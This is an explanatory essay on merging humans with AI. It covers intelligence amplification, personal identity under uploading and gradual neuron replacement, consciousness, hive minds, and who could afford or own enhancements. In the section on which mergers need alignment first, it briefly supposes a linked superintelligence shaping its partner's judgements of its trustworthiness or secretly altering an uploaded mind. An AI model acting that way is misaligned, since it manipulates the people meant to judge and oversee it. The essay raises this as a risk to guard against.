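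Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician formerly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Mother Jones, 2026), argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (as tsvibt, 2025) that building an AI that helps people takes more understanding than building one that harms them, so extra intelligence should favour the safer side. He also thinks humanity may get only one chance with superintelligence, so it is important to reason well beforehand. He adds that millions of geniuses who could cure diseases themselves would weaken the case for taking risks with AI.

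One danger is that some of the geniuses would build AI faster. tsvibt replies that smarter researchers would be more likely to recognise the risks of AI and stop building it, but admits that very intelligent people can still deceive themselves. The outcome would depend largely on who became smarter first and who employed them.

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of creating many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, so probably no one ever has. What we know of human nature would therefore be a less certain guide to how these people would behave. The claim in *Biological superintelligence* that enhancement avoids the alignment problem entirely is too strong. Beren asks what society would do if 10% of an enhanced generation turned out to be brilliant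 sociopaths plotting to take over, and finds no acceptable answer.

Enhancement would also take a long time. Beren estimates that methods such as large-scale embryo selection and gene editing would take 15 to 30 years to develop, and that the children would need at least 20 more to grow up. Allowing some years for them to then do research, he expects results in 40 to 50 years at the earliest. In 2024, Wiblin made a similar objection to merging. He thought dangerous AI could arrive within five to ten years and that good brain-computer interfaces would take longer. Human uploads will probably come too late as well.

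A commenter in *HIA and X-risk part 2* notes that brain implants or signalling molecules could in theory enhance people much faster than genetic methods, though no implant has done so yet. *New cause area* offers a better reply. It argues that enhancement can't replace a pause in AI development, which must come first, but that people would still need a way to end the pause safely, and enhancement might provide one in 40 years instead of 50.

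### Which mergers need alignment first

Aligning a superintelligence beforehand matters most if its link to the brain is two-way, because the AI could then influence the desires and judgements that its human partner would use to decide whether it was trustworthy. An exocortex that gradually took over the brain's work would carry the same risk if it had goals of its own. A link that only read brain signals would be somewhat safer, but people would still need to know that the AI would act on their wishes.

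Linking human brains into a group mind without AI would not require AI alignment, and neither would replacing neurons with simple devices that only copied their functions. People would still have to trust whoever designed and maintained the hardware. If the designer were a superintelligence, it would have to be aligned before the first operation.

The same applies to uploading. People who relied on a superintelligence to scan and reconstruct their brains would be trusting it with their motives as well as their lives, because it could alter the copy in ways no human could detect. If people did the work themselves, uploading could come before alignment was solved, and carefully chosen uploads might then help solve it. But this would require that no one build superintelligence for decades, and people would still have to make sure that the uploads could be trusted.

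## Whether a person survives merging with AI or with other minds

Suppose a trustworthy AI helps a woman upload herself with a perfect scan. Someone wakes up in the computer with her memories and sense of humour, sure of being her. If that person is right, the woman has escaped a body that was going to die. If not, she died during the scan and someone else has her memories.

Chalmers separates the question of whether the upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person. A twin who matched the woman molecule for molecule would be just as conscious as she is, but if someone killed her, she would be dead even if the twin lived on. An upload could likewise be conscious without being her.

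### What keeps someone the same person

A person's body, memories and character normally stay together, so nobody has to decide which of them matters for survival. Merging with AI could separate them.

On the bodily account, a person is a living organism, or at least a living brain, and survives only as long as that organism or brain does. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, call one version brain-based materialism. On this view, thinking depends on the brain and can't move to another material, so someone who replaced brain tissue with chips would cease to exist.

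The psychological account goes back to John Locke in the seventeenth century. In its modern form, a person continues to exist through a chain of memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits, with each stage growing out of the one before. On this account, a woman of 80 who remembers nothing of being 8 is still the same person if she remembers being 40 and, at 40, remembered being 8.

Ray Kurzweil holds a version called the pattern view, or patternism. *Artificial You*, a book review in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes it as the psychological account combined with the theory that the mind is a computation. Kurzweil wrote, "I am rather like the pattern that water makes in a stream," which stays while the water constantly changes. He exaggerated when he claimed that even neurons replace all their molecules within a month, since neurons keep most of their DNA for life, but people do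 survive the replacement of much of their matter.

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit questioned whether survival requires being the same person. He imagined a machine that records the state of all his cells, destroys his body and radios the information to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect copy. Some people think this would be the fastest way to travel, while others think it would be a terrible mistake.

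Parfit's main argument uses a person who divides. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half the brain of a patient with severe epilepsy, and the patient survives. Suppose they could also move half a brain into a new body, and that each half of one man's brain held all his memories and character. If they transplanted one half and destroyed the other, he would survive. If they transplanted both, two people would wake up, each related to him exactly as the single survivor would have been. He can't be both, because they are two people who will lead different lives, and neither is a better candidate than the other. Strictly speaking, then, he no longer exists. But it would be odd if an operation that worked twice were as bad for him as one that failed. Parfit concluded that people should care about their psychological connection to someone in the future, which this man has to two people, and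 that identity matters only because it usually comes with that connection.

David Lewis replied that two people had shared the man's body all along, and that each survived the operation. This keeps identity important, but it means nobody could count the people in a room without knowing which of them would later divide. In *The Unimportance of Being Any Future Person*, Gustafsson (2018) argues that Parfit's argument does not refute the view that what matters is being identical with someone alive at the future time in question, and he develops a version that does.

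Someone who believes in souls would want to know whether the soul passes to the upload, and no scan could check that. On the "no-self" view, associated with Buddhism and David Hume, there was never a self, so the question of whether it survives doesn't arise.

Philosophers disagree about these questions. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34% favoured a psychological account of personal identity and 17% a biological one. Asked about a machine like Parfit's, 38% chose survival and 31% death. In a 2020 follow-up that asked directly about uploading, about 28% chose survival and 54% death. Doubts about whether software can be conscious may explain some of the difference.

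### A scan that leaves the original alive

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that people who merge with AI could end their own lives without knowing it. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from the book, illustrates her argument with the plot of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The android will take over his possessions and legal identity while the original Jake lives out his days on the moon. Jake lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, but when a doctor tells him the scan is finished, he finds that he is still in the body with the tumour.

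Both Jakes have the same pattern, so on the pattern view both are Jake. But they are two people, so they can't both be him. Schneider concludes that having someone's pattern isn't enough to be that person. A defender of the pattern view could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, as the man who climbs out of the scanner does. That would settle which one is Jake, but it would also mean that nobody survives by having their pattern sent to a computer somewhere else. If the scan destroyed the original, the company would have killed its customer and created a replacement.

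Jake's disappointment is weaker evidence than it appears, because the android also remembers lying in the scanner and would report that the procedure had worked. Before the scan, perhaps Jake should have expected two futures, one of which would be short.

Turner and Schneider also object to the pattern view because a program is a list of instructions, as abstract as an equation, whereas a mind exists in time and makes things happen. A supporter of uploading can answer that the person is the running program, which uses electricity and can move a robot's arm. But two computers running the same program produce two separate runs, so this answer brings back the problem of copies.

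Chalmers gives the problem a more general form. In his example, a man called Dave is uploaded using a scan that leaves him unharmed, so there is now a BioDave and a DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If so, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

One reply is that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. BioDave is the closest continuer while he is alive, and DigiDave is once BioDave is gone. But whether Dave survives as the upload then depends on events that don't affect the upload. If a technician forgot to destroy the original brain, that mistake alone would stop DigiDave from being Dave.

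Chalmers thinks optimists do better to follow Parfit and treat the scan as a division, in which Dave survives as both even though he is strictly identical with neither. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, defends uploading in a similar way. Two printed copies of a novel are separate "tokens" of a single "type", and burning one copy doesn't destroy the novel. Walker accepts that an upload is a new token, but argues that saving the type may be worth losing the original token.

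These replies are more convincing before the scan than after it. Beforehand, Dave can look forward to both lives. A year later, BioDave has had experiences that DigiDave doesn't share, and hearing that DigiDave is doing well would be little comfort if the company came to destroy him. If it came an hour after the scan, he would have less to lose. Sotala and Valpola suggest that minds with a flexible sense of identity might regard the deletion of a recent copy as no worse than brief amnesia.

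### Neurons replaced one at a time

Gradual replacement avoids this problem because there is never a second Dave. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1% of Dave's brain every month with circuits that do exactly the same job, so that after 100 months nothing biological is left. It is hard to believe that any single operation killed him. But if he survived each one, he is the same person at the end as at the beginning. Someone who insists that one operation was fatal would have to say which neuron made the difference, even though neurons die naturally all the time.

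Arguments that proceed by tiny steps can mislead. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but removing them all does not. Survival might likewise come in degrees, in which case Dave was slowly dying throughout. Chalmers admits this is possible but sees no reason to believe it, since the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain doesn't seem to kill anyone slowly.

A supporter of the bodily account can argue that ordinary replacement keeps an organism alive by exchanging living matter for living matter. A chip doesn't grow, feed or repair itself as a cell does, so each operation leaves less of the organism. On this account Dave dies, even if he never notices and nobody can say in which month it happens.

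Chalmers then imagines speeding the process up. If Dave can survive it over 100 months, he can presumably survive it over hours, or even minutes. Instant destructive uploading is the limit of this series, so perhaps he survives that too. Chalmers acknowledges that this argument and the one from BioDave and DigiDave can't both be sound. He thinks pessimists should reply that a person survives only if there are intermediate stages. People generally accept that a ship remains the same ship if its owners replace the planks one by one, but not that a duplicate built from scratch is the same ship.

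The argument for survival is even stronger if the patient stays awake. Replacing one neuron wouldn't interrupt the stream of consciousness, so a single stream would run from the first operation to the last. Chalmers considers this a very strong reason to think the person survives. He is reasonably confident about gradual uploading and would happily choose it over keeping a biological brain that was falling behind. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate to try it.

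The gradual method only postpones the problem of copies. Once Dave's mind runs on hardware, anyone who can read out its state can duplicate it. He would then face the same questions as someone who had been scanned, although he would at least have survived the move to hardware.

### An AI part that keeps growing

These arguments assume that each new part does exactly what the old one did, but people would merge with superintelligence in order to think differently. Turner and Schneider imagine a shop in 2045, the Center for Mind Design, that sells a package called "Merge". Over five years, it enhances all of a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider considers someone who adds a chip for memory, another for the Internet years later, and then more. She asks when that person stops being the one who started.

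Suppose a woman's AI addition begins with 1% of her brain's capacity and doubles every year, while her brain stays the same. Her brain's share of the combined capacity falls to about 44% after seven years, 9% after ten and 0.01% after twenty. On the bodily account, she survives for as long as her brain does, and the AI is an accessory, however large it grows. She dies when her brain dies, even if the other 99.99% of the system keeps running and Hutter is right that the biological part had become superfluous.

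The psychological account gives a more complicated answer, because each stage of a mind can follow from the last even as less and less of the original remains. Suppose that each year she loses 10% of what is left of her original memories, beliefs and aims. No single year would look like a death, but about 12% would be left after 20 years and half a percent after 50. Chalmers thinks a person could reasonably be said to survive even a completely new mental architecture, provided each stage followed psychologically from the last. For Parfit, the direct connections between the earlier and later minds also matter, so she would have less reason to care about the later mind as those connections faded.

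She might instead lose nothing and add ten thousand times as much. Her original mind would then survive in full as a small part of a much larger one, much as a child's mind grows into an adult's. An adult knows vastly more than a two-year-old and remembers almost nothing of being two, but nobody thinks the toddler died. This is a good reason for optimism if the new mind still acts on her original concerns, but a poor one if her memories are stored and never used, or if the AI gave her new desires by stimulating her brain, since those desires wouldn't have grown out of her own thinking.

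The pattern view has more trouble with merging than with uploading. If a person is a particular computational pattern, then changing the pattern enough should end the person, and becoming superintelligent would require enormous changes. A supporter could allow the pattern to change gradually, but then survival would depend on the unbroken chain, as it does on the psychological account.

| Account | Scan that leaves the original alive | Neurons replaced one at a time | AI part grows until the brain is a tiny share |
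|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Only the original is the person | The person dies at some point, perhaps without noticing | The person lives until the brain dies |
| Psychological | Both qualify, so a further rule must choose between them | The person survives | The person survives if each stage grows out of the last |
| Pattern | Both count as one person, which is impossible | The person survives | Doubtful, because the pattern changes |
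| Parfit | The copy has most of what matters, whoever it is | What matters survives | Less of what matters survives as old connections fade |

Turner and Schneider write that knowingly giving up an essential part of oneself for greater intelligence would be "tantamount to suicide". Since nobody knows which parts are essential, they recommend "metaphysical humility". They provisionally advise people to choose biological enhancements over those that replace brain tissue.

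That is sensible advice for a healthy person, who can wait. For someone about to die, even a 28% chance of surviving as an upload would be better than none, provided the upload could expect a decent life. Sam Altman's plans are closer to this second case. Torres reports that Altman has signed up with Nectome, a company that wants to preserve brains for later uploading, to have his preserved when he dies. Chalmers points out that a preserved brain might instead be revived one day, which would be more like waking from a coma. Someone who doubts that people survive uploading could leave instructions to wait for revival.

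### Whether anyone would be there

All of this assumes that the machine has experiences. Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* warns that if microchips can't support consciousness, replacing parts of the brain with them would diminish or end a person's conscious life. The person might go on talking and working as before without experiencing anything.

Biological theories of consciousness imply this about any machine. Functionalist theories instead hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers supports functionalism with another thought experiment about gradual replacement. By assumption, the new parts work just like the old ones, so the patient behaves normally and keeps saying that he sees colours. If his consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, must have ended it. If it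 faded, he would at some stage be seeing in black and white, for example, while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would remain.

People can be very wrong about their own experience, though. Some patients blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. But they also walk into furniture, so their brains are clearly working differently, whereas Chalmers's patient has no such fault. His argument is fairly persuasive for replacement parts that work perfectly, but nobody knows how to build them.

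The argument is less persuasive for an emulation on an ordinary computer. Chalmers thinks simulating consciousness is more like simulating a computer, which really does compute, than like simulating a rainstorm, which makes nothing wet. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory implies the opposite. It ties consciousness to the way a system's physical parts affect one another, and an ordinary computer scores very low on the theory's measure whatever program it runs. If the theory is right, a brain rebuilt from artificial neurons might be conscious while a perfect emulation of the same brain in a data centre felt nothing. On the pattern view, that emulation could still be the same person as the original, so a person could survive without ever experiencing anything again.

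Asking an upload whether it is conscious wouldn't help, because an accurate copy would say yes even if it wasn't. Chalmers expects most people to accept uploads once their friends and relatives have uploaded and seem normal. He is probably right, but their acceptance wouldn't be evidence that uploads are conscious, because people would accept them just as readily if they felt nothing.

Aaronson asks whether trillions of identical copies of a conscious upload would each have their own awareness or share a single one that experienced far more than any human does. Copies that run separately and have different experiences would soon have different thoughts, so it is hard to see how they could share one mind unless something connected them.

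### From two minds to one

Sotala and Valpola describe how such a connection might work between living people. Areas of the cortex constantly compete over what to represent, and signals from neighbouring areas influence the outcome, so the areas usually settle on the same object. People experience this as paying attention to that object. If an exocortex or a direct link let two brains influence each other strongly enough, they might also settle on the same object, and two streams of attention would become one. Each brain would first have to learn what the other's signals meant, which might take days but more likely months or years.

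Their main evidence is that two minds seem to appear when surgeons cut the connection between the brain's halves, sometimes done to treat epilepsy. In the classic experiments, researchers briefly showed a word on the left side of the patient's view, so that only the right half of the brain received it. The patient reported seeing no word, because speech usually depends on the left half, but could pick out the matching object with the left hand.

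Later work has made it less certain that the surgery creates two minds. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who couldn't compare pictures shown to different halves of the brain but could say, or indicate with either hand, whether something had appeared anywhere in view. The researchers concluded that the surgery had divided perception but not consciousness. Others think the halves may still exchange information through deeper parts of the brain or through body movements. In either case, the two halves grew up together in one body, an advantage that two adults linked by a cable would not have.

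Conjoined twins who share brain tissue are a closer natural example. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay most sensory signals to the cortex. Their family and doctors have described one girl responding to things that only the other could see or taste. They also have different personalities and disagree with each other. Researchers have published few controlled tests of what the twins share, so these reports leave a lot uncertain, but they suggest that two people can share some experiences through a physical link and remain two people. A much denser link directly between two cortices might have a different effect.

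Suppose a denser link combined two men, Albert and Bob, into a single mind, which Sotala and Valpola call Albob. It remembers both lives and may feel like both men. Some psychological accounts imply that both have survived. Others allow each person only one predecessor at a time, which would make Albob someone new and mean that neither man had survived. If both brains are still alive, a supporter of the bodily account could say that neither man has died, although neither can think alone any more. Cutting the link might produce two minds again, but each would have changed during the merger. Sotala and Valpola ask whether forcing someone into such a union would amount to murder. If the union couldn't be undone, the victim would lose nearly everything a murder victim loses.

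Competition could also change how much people care whether they survive a merger. Sotala and Valpola compare linked minds to bacteria, which swap genes freely because it helps them survive. Uploads willing to merge or share memories might outcompete and outnumber those who guarded their identities. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes a similar pressure towards groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. After enough of this selection, nearly everyone might believe that losing one's identity was harmless, whether or not it was, because those who disagreed would have left fewer copies.

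### The case for a hive mind

Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, argue that people should be open to joining hive minds. They measure how close a group is by its rational unity and its phenomenological unity. Rational unity is the degree to which members share beliefs, aims and decisions, as people in a close couple or a well-run company partly do. Phenomenological unity is the degree to which they share experiences, such as seeing through one another's eyes. Members of a broad hive mind still count as individuals, while those of a narrow one have merged so completely that nobody could recover them separately.

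They give four reasons to want this. Sharing experiences would remove the last barriers to intimacy. Groups that think together could solve problems too large for any individual. People who stopped seeing themselves as separate might become less selfish, as Parfit said he did after changing his view of identity. And many people find meaning in joining something larger than themselves that will outlast them.

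Most of these benefits require only a broad hive mind. For example, a grandmother could watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes and still be herself. The argument that merging could extend life requires more. Danaher and Petersen note that companies outlive their founders, but the founders don't benefit from this. Someone who joined a group mind to avoid death would benefit only if they still existed in some form to enjoy the extra years.

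Danaher and Petersen answer two critics who think individuality is hard to give up. Christine Korsgaard argued that a person has to act as a unit because a single body can do only one thing at a time, so its competing motives must be reconciled in one plan. Tim Christie argued that human morality rests on the biological fact that people are separate organisms, and that the morality of a Borg-like collective would be almost unimaginably different. Danaher and Petersen reply that technology could change the facts both arguments depend on. They also mention people, such as the philosopher Galen Strawson, who say they have no strong sense of being one continuing self. But Strawson still has one body and makes his own decisions, so his example shows only that people can do without a life story, not that they can do without individuality.

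Sebo, in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, suggests that linked minds would unsettle individualistic ideas about what people owe one another. Consent is one example. Danaher and Petersen insist that nobody should be forced to join a hive mind, and that members who remain individuals should be free to leave. They accept that joining a narrow hive mind may be more like consensual euthanasia or suicide, although some parts of the person would live on. They advise trying moderate forms before doing anything irreversible. However, after sharing desires with a group for a year, a person might no longer be able to tell whether the wish to go further was their own.

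### Survival or extinction

Altman hoped that merging would let people survive alongside superintelligence. A person would survive getting an implant that left their brain healthy and their aims intact, on every account of personal identity on which people can survive at all. They would survive gradual replacement on most of those accounts, but whether they would survive destructive uploading is disputed. A narrow hive mind would end its members as individuals, even as its defenders describe it. So the claim that people survive merging is most secure for the mildest mergers, which would also do the least to help them keep pace with AI.

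Torres argues the opposite, on the grounds that uploads, or "digital posthumans", would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories and personality traits so easily that they would merge into one hive mind. Uploading alone wouldn't create a hive mind, since two uploads could run on separate computers for centuries without exchanging a thought. But Torres is right that software would not be *Homo sapiens* biologically, however human its character.

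A species can end without anyone dying. Suppose everyone alive replaced their brain over 100 months, moved into software and had no biological children. If the psychological account is true and the software is conscious, they would all survive, but no biological humans would be left. If everyone instead went through a destructive scan and the bodily account is true, they would all be dead, even though the minds running on the computers would deny it.

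In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguished between our species disappearing and it disappearing without successors. If everyone uploaded, this would be extinction only in the first sense. How bad that would be depends partly on whether the people survived and partly on what else is valuable. Someone who cares mainly about persons might not mind the change, while someone who values pregnancy, childhood and living bodies would consider it a great loss even if nobody died.

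Neither sense applies as long as some biological humans who refuse to merge keep having children. Implants wouldn't end the species either, because people with implants can still have children in the ordinary way. A partial merger would lead to extinction only if the remaining humans later died out, for example because they could no longer afford land, food or energy.

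## Who could afford to merge and who would own the artificial part

People who want to merge with AI but cannot pay for it could end up in much the same position as those who refuse on principle. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that human enhancement could greatly increase inequality unless governments recognise the danger and equalise access to the technology.

### If intelligence were for sale

One argument starts from the observation that the gap between the most and least intelligent humans is small compared with the gap between humans and the next most intelligent species. Today a billionaire can buy good schools and expert advice, but not a much better brain. If enhancements went on sale, the wealthiest people could become orders of magnitude more productive than everyone else.

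They would then keep buying for fear of being overtaken, while everyone else relied on the public domain. Korinek and Stiglitz think the pressure to buy would be strongest in markets where the winner takes nearly everything, and among people who judge how well off they are by comparing themselves with others. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls the two classes that could result "the gods" and "the useless".

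Korinek and Stiglitz also compare enhancement with healthcare in countries where access depends more on what people can pay. In the United States, the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor has widened in recent decades, partly because of unequal access to care and expensive new treatments. The differences between countries are even greater. When Korinek and Stiglitz wrote, people in the richest countries could expect to live two-thirds longer than people in the least developed ones. They think societies' choices about enhancement could differ just as much.

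Equal access would be harder to achieve for enhancement than for healthcare. Most medical treatment aims to restore normal health, so a government can set a standard and try to reach it for everyone. Enhancement has no natural stopping point, so even if a country gave everyone last year's best implant, the rich could still buy a newer, better one. Korinek and Stiglitz also mention performance-enhancing drugs, which sports authorities regulate strictly. Those authorities can do so because they decide who may compete, but nobody has that power over the world economy.

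### How far behind the public would be

The size of the gap depends on how quickly the best technology improves and how long the public has to wait for it:

gap = 2<sup>lag ÷ doubling time</sup>

Suppose the best enhancement doubles in ability every year, and the version everyone can afford is five years behind. The best version is then 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, times as capable. If ability doubles every six months instead, the same five-year lag makes the best version 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000, times as capable.

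| Best version doubles every | Public 3 months behind | 1 year behind | 5 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 2 times | 32 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 1,024 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 10 times | About 104,000 times |

The last row uses the 2026 doubling rate that METR found for AI's time horizon. A 104,000-fold gap in time horizon would not mean an equally large gap in intelligence.

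If progress is steady, the ratio between the best version and the public version stays the same. When the best version goes from 32 to 64 in a year, the public version goes from 1 to 2, so the best is still 32 times better. The ratio grows only if the technology starts doubling faster or the public has to wait longer. The absolute difference keeps growing, though, from 31 to 62 in this example. If progress stopped, the public would catch up after five years, but by then the rich could have used their lead to buy land and companies, which they would keep.

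Patents are one cause of delay, and Korinek and Stiglitz note that longer patents keep inventions out of the public domain for longer. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the date of application. If ability doubled every year, people limited to inventions with expired patents would have about a millionth of the ability of people using the newest ones. That is close to the worst case. Companies usually sell older products cheaply long before their patents run out, so how quickly prices fall matters more than how long patents last.

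### Whether prices would fall fast enough

Ray Kurzweil thinks ordinary people could afford to merge. In 2014 Joseph Ting, who taught public health, wrote to him, worried that an elite would dominate the Singularity. Kurzweil replied, in *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014), that information technology has a deflation rate of about 50%. Only wealthy people could afford mobile phones 15 years earlier, but by 2014 the world had about six billion of them. In his view, the rich get a new technology while it still works badly, and it is almost free by the time engineers have perfected it.

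Ting answered that the cheapest phones had improved but had not caught up with the best. The latest iPhone was still far better than a basic Nokia that couldn't connect to the internet, and networks in poor countries were often slow. VentureBeat makes the same point about brains, suggesting that if an ordinary person could multiply their brainpower by 50, a plutocrat might multiply theirs by 1,000. Afflictor's *Nanobots Will Be Available To Everyone* accepts that access would probably spread as Kurzweil expects, but points out that smartphones have not made people more equal.

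Kurzweil and his critics can both be right, because he is describing how soon people can afford a particular ability and they are describing how far people remain behind the leaders. *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) observes that the price of any given feature in consumer electronics usually falls, while the price of the newest technology stays roughly constant.

AI prices have followed this pattern. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (fragments of text) between November 2022 and October 2024. The price fell more than 280-fold, whereas halving every year would have cut it about fourfold. By July 2025, around 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week, most of them without paying.

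The most expensive AI subscriptions rose in price. In 2025 OpenAI charged $20 a month for its standard paid plan and $200 for its top individual plan, while Google charged about $250 for its top plan. A year of OpenAI's top plan cost more than twice the average annual income in any country the World Bank classed as low-income. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the "Global South".

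Subscribers on the $20 plan could use most of the same models as those on the $200 plan, but less often. The lag was therefore much shorter than five years for people who could pay even a little. But in a merger, the amount of AI a person could run would matter more. Someone who could afford to run a thousand copies of a superintelligence would have a large advantage over someone who could run only one copy of the same model. A developer could also keep its strongest model for its own use and refuse to sell it at any price.

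Implants may not get cheaper as quickly as software, because they require surgery. *How Much Does Neuralink Cost in 2026?* (Hale, 2026) reports that Neuralink has not set a price and that people in its trials pay nothing. *The costs behind Elon Musk's Neuralink clinical trials* (Becker's Spine Review) reports that in 2023 the company expected each operation to cost $10,500 for examinations, parts and labour, and insurers to pay about $40,000.

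Later documents for investors don't suggest that the price will fall. According to Reuters' *Neuralink targets $1 billion revenue by 2031, Bloomberg News reports* (2025), the company planned 2,000 operations a year and $100 million in revenue once regulators had approved its first device, which it expected by 2029. By 2031 it wanted 20,000 operations and at least $1 billion. Both targets work out at about $50,000 per operation, despite the tenfold growth in operations. Musk has said that an implant could eventually cost $1,000 to $2,000, with an operation lasting ten minutes, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. But a company with few competitors could cut its costs without cutting its price.

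Neuralink has also fallen behind its plans before. In 2023 it planned 117 operations by the end of 2026, but in late November 2026 it had just over 30 participants.

If an implant operation cost $50,000, some people who lacked the cash could borrow it. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, cite a study that linked each additional IQ point to 2.1% more income for men and 3.6% more for women. If an implant had the effect of ten extra points, a man earning $60,000 might earn nearly $14,000 more a year and could repay the loan in about four years, ignoring interest. The extra income might shrink if everyone else got the implant too, and banks would be less willing to lend to people who were old or unable to work.

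Governments could pay instead, but Sparrow argues that people underestimate the cost. To keep enhancements from going out of date, the state would have to update everyone's every few years. Giving a $50,000 implant to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $17 trillion. Replacing them every five years would average $3.4 trillion a year, roughly two-thirds of what the country spends on healthcare. If each implant cost $2,000, the average would be $136 billion a year.

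Some people might be unable to update their implants at any price. Surgery can leave scar tissue that makes a later operation harder, and some implants may work well only in people who receive them as young children, whose brains adapt more easily. Sparrow imagines people being at their most capable, relative to others, for two or three years in their early twenties and then being out of date for the rest of their lives. This would be less of a problem if most of the AI ran on outside computers, because engineers could upgrade it without touching the brain and only the interface would become outdated.

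Uploads would avoid surgery on a living brain, but running one on 20,000 of today's chips would cost about $350 million a year, at an estimated rental price of $40,000 an hour. If the price halved every year, as Kurzweil's rule suggests, the annual cost would fall to about $43,000 in 13 years. If computing power per dollar doubled only about every two years, the rate Korinek and Stiglitz give, the same drop would take about 26 years.

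### Being ahead and being better off

How much a gap matters depends partly on what people want the extra intelligence for. Bostrom and Sandberg use the term "positional good" for something whose value depends on other people not having it. Suppose two equally good lawyers are competing for a contract worth $10 million, so each can expect $5 million on average. An enhancement costing $3 million would guarantee victory over an unenhanced rival. If one lawyer buys it, the other has to buy it too or lose. Once both have it, their chances are equal again, but each can expect only $2 million, and the only one who has gained is the seller, who made $6 million.

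If every enhancement worked like this, buying one would be a waste. Bostrom and Sandberg argue that most mental abilities are different, because a good memory or a creative mind is worth having even if everyone has one. Enhanced people could also help people who weren't. For example, someone who couldn't afford to merge might survive cancer because a merged researcher had found a cure. That person would be further behind the leaders than anyone is today but still better off than before, if they could afford the cure.

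Sparrow is less optimistic. He argues that even a beneficial enhancement could leave people worse off overall if falling behind harmed them more than the enhancement helped them. People might then rationally prefer that nobody could buy it. This is more likely when enhancements improve quickly and are hard to update.

Useful enhancements can also become hard to refuse. Bostrom and Sandberg mention the suggestion that passengers and patients might prefer airlines and hospitals whose staff took drugs to stay alert. Workers who declined the drugs could then lose their jobs. Literacy is already hard to refuse, because schools require children to learn to read and adults who can't read miss out on much of modern life. Allen Buchanan and colleagues use the term "dominant cooperative framework" for shared arrangements that people need certain abilities to join. Learning to read changes how the brain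 processes language, yet hardly anyone objects to the pressure to learn. If merging became equally normal, Bostrom and Sandberg's reasoning suggests that people might lose sympathy for those who refused.

But merging, unlike learning to read, could require further upgrades and a monthly fee, and a company could take the new abilities away.

Merging might reduce the inequality that comes from differences in talent. Bostrom and Sandberg note tentative evidence from drug studies that enhancement helps less able people most. The AI would supply nearly all of a merged person's ability, so two people with the same AI would perform similarly whatever their brains were like. Differences in performance would then depend largely on which AI each person could afford.

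Unequal access to merging is a problem only if merging is good for people. If destructive uploading kills the people who undergo it, for example, those who can't afford it will be better off. The bioethicist Leon Kass, whom Bostrom and Sandberg quote, compared complaints about unequal access to complaining that portions of contaminated food are too small.

### Owning or renting the artificial part

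Torres asks who will own the computers that digital minds run on, and whether poor people as well as billionaires would have the chance to merge. Torres argues that technology oligarchs would never let the masses join them, because the oligarchs already live in gated communities and build bunkers. But wanting a private bunker is weak evidence about whom they would accept as customers. Many of them became rich by selling to as many people as possible. A company that could charge a billion people for merging would have a strong reason to let them in, at least while it had enough computing power, though much would then depend on the terms it offered.

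Owning the artificial part of a mind could mean owning the implant, the computer, the AI software or the memories stored with it. A merged person might own the implant and rent the rest, much as people own their phones but use many apps under licence.

Suppose a woman earns $60,000 a year by herself and $500,000 after merging, and her AI costs $40,000 a year to run. If she owns the AI, she keeps $460,000 a year, minus whatever she paid for it. If she rents it from a company with no competitors, the company can charge her nearly $440,000 a year and still leave her slightly better off than before. If several companies compete, the fee should fall towards $40,000. Korinek and Stiglitz make the general point that innovators can earn more than their costs when competition is weak, and they discuss antitrust policy and changes to intellectual property rights as ways to share those profits.

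Competition between companies would protect her best before she merged. After ten years, she might have forgotten how to do the job alone, and might be able to earn only $20,000 without the AI. The company could then charge her nearly $480,000. A rival's lower price would help only if she could take her memories and habits with her.

A company could also make money from her without charging a high fee. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, report that Synchron sees its implants as a way to collect neural data from whole populations to train AI. They also warn that implants could use brain data to keep people engaged for longer, as many apps are already designed to do. Erler and Müller add that the seller of an AI adviser could program it to favour the company or its business partners. A merged person might have to use the same AI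 to judge whether its advice was biased, whereas someone with an outside adviser can think the advice over and ask a friend for a second opinion.

| What happens | Person owns the artificial part | Person rents it |
|---|---|---|
| Merging raises their earnings | They keep what remains after costs | The company can take much of the gain if it has few competitors |
| A better version appears | They pay to upgrade or fall behind | The fee may cover the upgrade |
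| The company changes the software | They may be able to keep the old version | They may have to accept the change |
| The company closes | They keep the equipment but may lose repairs and updates | The service stops |

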